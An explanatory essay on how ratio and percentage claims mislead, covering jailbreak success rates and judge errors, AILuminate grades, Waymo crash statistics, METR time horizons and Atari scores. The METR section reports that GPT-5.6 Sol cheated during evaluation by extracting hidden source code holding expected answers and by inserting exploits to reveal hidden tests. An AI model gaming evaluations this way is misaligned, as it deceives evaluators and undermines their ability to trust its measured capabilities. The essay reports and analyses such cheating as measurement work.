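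Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates can be compared meaningfully if they meet two conditions. The quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the rates must be valid measurements of those quantities. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Even a statistically significant difference would be little evidence of which treatment is better.

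A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 and concluded that the first method was more effective. But the first method's score came from the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second's came from a single response. A request with a 1 percent chance of success on one try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the ratio of nearly three to one can't show which method works better.

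The baseline rate also depends on the number of tries. Another study gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request and reported a success rate of 0.88 for the best method against Llama 2. Its baseline was 0.31, the rate for the same requests with no attack method and one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries as well and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but the method's apparent advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.8 to about 1.06.

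Even with equal numbers of tries, the tester still chooses the prompts. The study of 17 methods used 160 supposedly harmful requests, written to match categories in AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly allowed. The study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That result is much less alarming if most of the requests were not clearly forbidden.

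Harmless prompts in a test also shrink the percentage difference between models. Suppose one model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and another with 10, a reduction of 50 percent. If the tester adds 100 harmless requests that both models answer, and the judge counts those answers as successes too, the rates become 60 and 55 percent, a reduction of only 8 percent. If the tester instead adds 100 requests that both models always refuse, the rates become 10 and 5 percent, so the relative risk is still one half but the risk difference falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

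The judge's mistakes distort the rates too. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average. If r is the true rate, t is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then

judged rate = t × r + f × (1 − r) = (t − f) × r + f

If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless responses, a model with no harmful responses gets a judged rate of f instead of zero. When the judge's error rates are the same for every model, this shift turns a ratio scale into an interval scale. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. True rates of 2 and 1 percent become judged rates of 2.78 and 1.89 percent, so a 50 percent reduction looks like a 32 percent one. The difference changes much less, from 1 percentage point to 0.89. Testers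 who know f can recover the true ratio by subtracting f from each judged rate before dividing.

That repair works only if t and f are the same for both models, or if testers know them for each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's responses correctly. But the judge makes different mistakes on the two models, so it reports average rates of 0.60 and 0.46. (Values of t and f that produce these rates are 0.90 and 0.30 for one model and 0.76 and 0.16 for the other.) The second model looks 23 percent safer, although both are equally safe. Judges made uneven mistakes of this kind in one published test, where they often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's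 accuracy separately for each model.

### AILuminate's relative grades

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely backed safety benchmark that grades chatbots by relative risk. The benchmark sends each chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to bad financial advice, and a group of specialised AI models judges whether each response violates its rules. The relative risk is the chatbot's percentage of violating responses divided by the percentage for a reference system.

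| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference system's rate |
| Good | more than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times |
| Fair | at least 1.5 and less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons, the non-profit association that runs the benchmark, gives the same multiples on its website. Only "Excellent" uses an absolute rate, and no system had come close to it when version 1.0 appeared. By the rule of three, a system would have to answer about 3,000 prompts without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate was under 0.1 percent.

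The reference system is a composite of the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The benchmark uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard, so at least two small, open models always earn "Good" or better. A model's grade can therefore change even when the model hasn't. With a violation rate of 0.6 percent and a reference rate of 1 percent, the ratio is 0.6 and the grade is "Good". If better small models bring the reference rate down to 0.35 percent, the ratio rises to 1.7 and the same model earns "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues intend the reference to improve over time so that expectations rise with the state of the art, but these changes make grades from different years unsuitable for measuring progress.

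Judging errors also affect the grades. AILuminate's designers tuned its judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less than scores because the reference system's score has the same bias. The bias would cancel if it multiplied both scores by the same factor, but false alarms mostly add to the scores, and adding a similar amount to both pulls their ratio towards 1. Suppose the judge catches every violation and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable responses, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1 percent. A system with a true rate of 0.4 percent should get "Very Good", but the judged rates are 1.4 percent for the system and 2.0 percent for the reference, so the ratio is 0.7 and the system gets "Good". A system with a true rate of 3 percent should get "Poor", but its judged ratio is 2.0 and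 it gets "Fair". The grades therefore tend to be too high for the worst systems and too low for the best. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a score can span more than one grade.

The grades also apply only to the prompts that MLCommons commissioned. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts were deliberate attacks. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a testing company adapted its prompts to the target, and their effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 percent within five rounds. A harmful-response rate depends on the people who wrote the prompts as well as on the model, and how determined those people were can matter more than the difference between two grades.

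### Crashes per mile

Crash rates for driverless cars have a more natural denominator than harmful-response rates do. A mile that a robotaxi drives through San Francisco to pick up a passenger is an instance of the activity whose safety people care about, whereas a test prompt only stands in for what users might ask. The company still chooses its cities and types of road, but no one designs the traffic its cars encounter.

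Waymo, the largest source of such data in the United States, has compared its cars with human drivers several times. The latest peer-reviewed comparison it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver. It divides crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

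| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where humans would have had about 58. Human drivers cover so many miles that nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's data. If the human rates are treated as exact, standard 95 percent intervals for the rate ratio run from 0.15 to 0.21 for injury crashes and from 0.01 to 0.15 for serious ones. The statistical uncertainty in "82 percent fewer injury crashes" is therefore about three percentage points either way, while the reduction behind "95 percent fewer serious crashes" could be anywhere from 85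 to 99 percent.

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so Waymo lists the reduction in both cities as 100 percent. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so the rule of three puts the true ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate below about 0.3. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having no such crashes there, so the 100 percent figure is very weak evidence of a reduction. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference.

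The overall percentage also hides large differences between types of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
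| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17 percent of human drivers' crashes but 48 percent of Waymo's. Waymo's rate of these crashes per mile is still about half the human rate, so the larger share doesn't mean its cars are more prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal crash reports. This approach doesn't need mileage data, which most companies don't publish, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

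Waymo's counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Many of the 88 front-to-rear crashes therefore probably involved someone hitting a Waymo from behind.

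IIHS counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. Accounting for sampling error alone, the interval for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 percent. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

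### Drivers, roads and unreported crashes

Streetsblog USA's title makes the common objection that the average human driver is too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. If sober and attentive drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's rate ratio of 0.18 would become 0.36, and "82 percent fewer" would become "64 percent fewer".

Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are now. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A comparison with taxi drivers is impossible for the same reason. Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but that comparison doesn't produce a crash rate. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of recent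 car models, which is a somewhat higher standard. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. The small difference suggests that older cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, but it doesn't show how much impaired or distracted drivers contribute.

Differences in roads also make crash rates hard to compare, since a quiet suburb is safer per mile than a city centre. Waymo takes its human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It acknowledges that the available data don't let it adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also acknowledges that its cities have little snow.

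The percentage reduction in crashes depends heavily on the local human crash rate. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 20 percent higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 0.56. Yet Waymo reports a larger reduction in San Francisco, 90 percent compared with 71 percent, because the human rate is 6.71 there and only 1.95 in Phoenix. For police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a larger reduction in Phoenix (76 percent) than in San Francisco (35 percent), and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where it had little data. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. The two studies also cover different periods and outcomes, and neither is enough to determine which city has gained more.

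Under-reporting is the hardest problem to fix. Companies have to report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, but people don't tell the police about half or more of all crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city and that it can't put an interval on the estimate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, some of which probably also go unreported, so those reductions may be understated.

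IIHS instead removed minor crashes from the driverless cars' record. It judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes, from Waymo and other companies, were serious enough for an ordinary person to report. This method avoids a national estimate but relies on the researchers' judgement. If they had counted 96 of Waymo's driverless crashes as reportable instead of 64, the 68 percent reduction would have been 52 percent. Even within one set of data, the reduction depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives the results of an earlier Waymo study, over 7.1 million miles, as 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries but only 55 percent fewer reported to the police.

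Crash rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022, American drivers covered 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with a rate of the second kind. Using the first would make Waymo's relative risk look nearly 1.8 times as high as it is.

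Reporting miles per crash instead of crashes per mile causes a different confusion. A car that goes 1,000,000 miles between crashes where humans go 750,000 gains 250,000 miles, as does one that goes 500,000 where humans go 250,000. But the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than humans, and the second has 50 percent fewer. Waymo takes this example from a checklist for safety studies that recommends reporting crashes per mile, because a given change in that rate always means the same change in the number of crashes over a fixed distance.

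Waymo makes this kind of slip when it discusses whether cheap robotaxi rides could increase traffic enough to cancel out the safety benefit. It says that since its cars reduce crashes by more than 80 percent, total driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before crashes went up. But if robotaxis replaced all human driving and had exactly 80 percent fewer crashes per mile, total driving would have to grow fivefold, an increase of 400 percent, to produce as many crashes as before. If instead every robotaxi mile were one that no one would otherwise have driven, even a small increase in driving would add crashes.

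## Task time horizons

METR, the research organisation behind the NanoGPT test, measures an AI model by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Time has a true zero, so a horizon of 120 minutes is twice a horizon of 60 minutes, and the ratio is the same in hours or seconds.

METR originally found that the time horizons of the best models were doubling about every seven months. News reports often turn this into a claim about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, describes AI as "getting twice as good" every seven months. This is a much stronger claim than METR's, and even the ratio between two horizons depends on the success rate, the set of tasks and the scoring rules.

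### From human times to a horizon

METR describes its procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. It has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
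2. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50% horizon.

The logistic curve turns a difference d into a success rate. METR (2026), in a March review of its own statistics, gives the formula for d:

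d = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, d is 0 and the predicted success rate is 50 percent, so h is the horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two lowers d by the same amount as going from one hour to two. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and each doubling of task length lowers d by 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 77 percent of 15-minute tasks, 65 percent of 30-minute tasks and 35 percent of two-hour tasks.

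These percentages are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An error in the human times doesn't affect the ratio between two horizons if it multiplies all the times by the same factor. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, all horizons would double and a twofold lead would still be twofold. Uneven errors can change the ratio. Lewis points out that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on some tasks from METR's codebase. Suppose such experts are twice as fast on one-hour tasks but ten times as fast on ten-hour tasks. Horizons of 1 and 10 hours would then be half an hour and 1 hour in expert time,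 so a tenfold lead would become twofold.

### Twice as long at 50 percent, equal at 80 percent

METR also reports 80% horizons, which it reads off the same curve. If β is the slope per doubling of task length, then

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386 / β)

The constant 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds of success at 80 percent. If two models have different slopes, the ratio between their time horizons changes with the success rate. The table shows two invented models, A with a slope of 0.6 and B with a slope of 0.4.

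| Success rate | A's horizon | B's horizon | B's divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours | 22 hours | 4.5 |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 2 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.9 |
| 90% | 4.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 0.6 |

The two curves cross at 15 minutes, where both models succeed 77 percent of the time. B does better on longer tasks and A on shorter ones, so "twice the horizon" describes only one point on each curve.

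The ratio between two models' time horizons can depend on the success rate used. On the original suite of tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's at 50% but only about 1.1 times at 80%. The models' ranking can also change. Grok 4 led o3 at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes to o3's 1 hour 32 minutes, but at 80% o3 was ahead of Grok 4 and tied with Claude Opus 4 at 20 minutes, then the record.

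Some of this may be an artefact of the fitting. The 80% horizon comes from a single curve with two adjustable numbers that has to fit the easy and hard tasks together, so results on hard tasks also affect it. One of the method's main developers explains in METR's January note that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model improved on hard tasks.

A model that does at least as well on every task can still get a lower horizon, so even ranking two models by horizon is not completely reliable. In its March review, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and moved the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks.

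METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a common slope, the term 2^(1.386 / β) cancels, and the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at every success rate. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 may therefore differ between 50 and 80 percent partly because of noise in the two models' slopes. Someone who needs 80 percent reliability on half-hour tasks would learn more from the models' actual success rates on tasks of about that length.

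Horizons at much higher success rates are not feasible to measure. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero and the ratio between any two would be undefined.

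### The same models on different tasks

In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and some of the ratios between them changed considerably.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
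| GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | 26 | 61 |
| Opus 4.5 divided by GPT-5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

None of the three models had changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but has a slightly different mix of difficulties, so it measures a slightly different quantity. Anyone claiming that one model has "twice the horizon" of another therefore needs to name the suite as well as the success rate.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The error raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the ratio between new and old models. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Lewis's essay, from August, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes.

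The corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon also changed little, the ratio between the two falls from about 2.5 to about 1.5. Most of the difference comes from a handful of tasks in which the model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks that Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

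Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just 5 of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. The times are also rough. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too high, because tasks whose times were overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. METR roughly estimates that adjusting for this would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, but warns against relying on the exact figure.

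The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the number literally. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Even so, METR wrote in a January note that it sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

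### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem became much worse when a model cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published the results on 26 June. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

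| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Divided by Opus 4.6's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.9 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given | over 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore slightly behind Opus 4.6, six times ahead or more than 22 times ahead, depending on the rule. METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement.

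Each rule for scoring cheating has a defect. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

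The largest figure, 270 hours, is at least nine times as long as any task in the suite. When a model passes nearly every task, it fails too few long ones to bring the curve down to 50 percent within the range tested, so the curve crosses 50 percent at a length extrapolated from the formula. METR judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

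### Three doubling times from one table

A doubling time is also a relative claim, since it is how long the best horizon takes to grow by a factor of two. METR's January table lists three doubling times, for different starting years.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

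The estimated yearly growth in horizons is therefore nearly fourfold or seventeenfold, depending on where the trend starts. Growth may really have accelerated, but the estimate also depends on the task suite. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The table predates the March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models, so 89 days is probably a little too short. The longest trend has a different weakness, because it uses results from the original suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

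Doubling times are still more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. Errors like these affect old and new models in similar proportions, so they mostly cancel out in the growth rate. METR may also have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, an error that wouldn't cancel out and that ErnestScribbler could not test.

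METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. Its title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues by saying that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These figures are second-hand and rounded. It would also be a mistake to divide a 40-hour week by Opus 4.6's 12 hours and call Astra's horizon 3.3 times as long, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

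Results were very different on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What a doubled horizon says about capability

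METR has repeatedly tried to correct misreadings of its chart. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and an experienced employee would often be much quicker. Adding up small jobs doesn't lengthen a horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

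Horizons also differ between kinds of work. The January note reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On one set of freelance software jobs, a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. A horizon would mean little for those jobs, because the method assumes that models succeed less often on longer tasks.

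Research inside an AI company is closer to METR's tasks, but the horizon still seems far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on that work was therefore probably under three hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The data support the claim of overstatement well if one reads the chart as a forecast for ordinary research. The only evidence that the gap is growing is a few months of one company's estimates, though they come from the work people want to know about.

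According to METR's January note, doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model with twice the horizon might need human help half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and so take longer to fix. Some work is not worth handing over until the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

Lewis makes a more general objection. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.5 would have 293 units of capability and Opus 4.6 would have 719. The 426-unit step between them would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, although Anthropic released the two models only two and a half months apart. Lewis concedes that this pair is extreme, since at the 80 percent level the step was only 40 percent as large as everything before it. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step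 than in its whole previous history, so other pairs give the same result. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes, and Opus 4.5's was 175 minutes longer.

Choosing a different zero point for capability does not change the conclusion, because the comparison is between differences in capability. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject the assumption that equal increases in the horizon are equal increases in capability.

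Lewis instead treats each doubling of the horizon as a roughly equal step in ability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. METR's own data fit this pattern, with each doubling adding about 6 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. Doublings also roughly track the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. At about 6 points per doubling, Opus 4.6's horizon of 2.5 times Opus 4.5's corresponds to solving about 8 more tasks in every 100.

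Neither description is uniquely correct. Employers pay for work by the hour, so someone could reasonably call a model twice as productive if it handles jobs twice as long. Lewis thinks this reading is not crazy but helps only a little, because horizons seem only loosely linked to economic usefulness. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's measurements of AI's effect on software engineers went from a 20 percent loss of productivity to a 20 percent gain, and the second figure comes with many caveats.

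If each doubling of the time horizon counts as an equal step in capability, then capability is naturally measured by the logarithm of the horizon, and "twice as capable" has no meaning. Changing minutes to hours shifts every logarithm by the same amount, so the logarithm is on an interval scale even though the horizon is on a ratio scale. In base 2, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 score 8.2 and 9.5 if the horizons are in minutes, which makes Opus 4.6 look 16 percent better. In hours they score 2.3 and 3.6, which makes it look 57 percent better, although the gap is 1.3 doublings in both units.

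## Scores as a share of the gap between two reference points

A gap fraction is the usual way to get a percentage from a score that has no maximum. It works even on an interval scale, such as the logarithm of a time horizon, where one score can't meaningfully be divided by another. On the logarithms of METR's January horizons, GPT-5 is 91 percent of the way from GPT-4, the lower reference point, to Claude Opus 4.5, the upper one, whether the horizons are in minutes or hours.

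A gap fraction is meaningful on an interval scale, where the zero and unit cancel as they did for the 20°C day, but not on an ordinal scale, where rescaling the scores can change the fraction without changing their order. For example, without the logarithms, GPT-5 is only 67 percent of the way from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, although the three models are in the same order.

The price is that the percentage describes the reference points as much as the system. The lower one serves as the zero and the distance between them as the unit, and the evaluator picks both. Some comparisons need only one of them. If systems A and B share a lower reference point l and an upper one u, then

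A's gap fraction / B's gap fraction = (A − l) / (B − l)

A's remaining gap / B's remaining gap = (u − A) / (u − B)

The claim "A covers twice as much of the gap as B" depends on the lower reference point but not the upper one, while "A leaves half as much of the gap uncovered as B" depends only on the upper one.

### Atari scores as a percentage of human play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers in the field have long tested their agents on several dozen games for the Atari 2600 console, most of which have no practical top score. Points also mean different things in different games. In Pong, the score is the difference between the two players' points and random play averages −20.7, so dividing one raw score by another makes no sense. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues introduced a gap fraction with random play at 0 percent and a human tester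 at 100 percent:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Researchers still use the 2015 reference scores. For Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent called DreamerV3 scored 384, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), so its human-normalised score is

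(384 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 382.3 / 28.8 = 13.3, or 1,327 percent

The percentage is so large because the tester beat random play by only 28.8 points. Each further point the agent scores adds about 3.5 percentage points.

How impressive a score of 100 percent is depends on the tester's skill, which papers describe differently. *Improving Weak World Models* calls the tester a professional, while Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, refer to an average human. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, attribute the same scores to a beginner and propose the human world record as the upper reference point instead. The table applies both upper reference points to DreamerV3.

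| Game | Random | Tester | World record | DreamerV3 | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 8,647 | 26,010 | 4,963% | 306% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 864 | 384 | 1,327% | 44% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 35,829 | 219,900 | 193,204 | 728% | 87% |

DreamerV3's percentage for Breakout is nearly twice its percentage for Crazy Climber when the tester's score is the upper reference point, but only about half of it when the record is used instead. Neither comparison shows how good the agent is at either game. The 4 percent for Alien also depends on an assumption, that every extra thousand points is an equal step. If every doubling of the score were an equal step, DreamerV3 would be 55 percent of the way from random play to the record in Alien.

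With the old reference point, Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median score of about 200 percent across games and a mean of about 800 percent. When Toromanoff and colleagues measured it against the records instead, its median was 4.2 percent and its mean was 24 percent, and it beat the record in only two games.

World records have a weakness as reference points because people set them over several hours of play, while most studies stop an agent after 30 minutes. Part of the gap between an agent's score and the record therefore comes from the difference in playing time. When Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow themselves, its mean score was 15 percent with a five-minute limit, 17 percent with 30 minutes and 25 percent with no limit. In a few games their agents were still scoring after 100 hours, and the researchers counted these infinite raw scores as 200 percent of the record.

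### How a few games dominate the mean

A mean of human-normalised scores gives more weight to games in which the human tester beat random play by a smaller margin. In Video Pinball, the extreme case, random play earns 15,721 points and the tester earned 17,668, but the world record is 89,218,328, or about 4.6 million percent after normalisation. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the record holders average 99,300 percent over 58 games, and Video Pinball alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of that.

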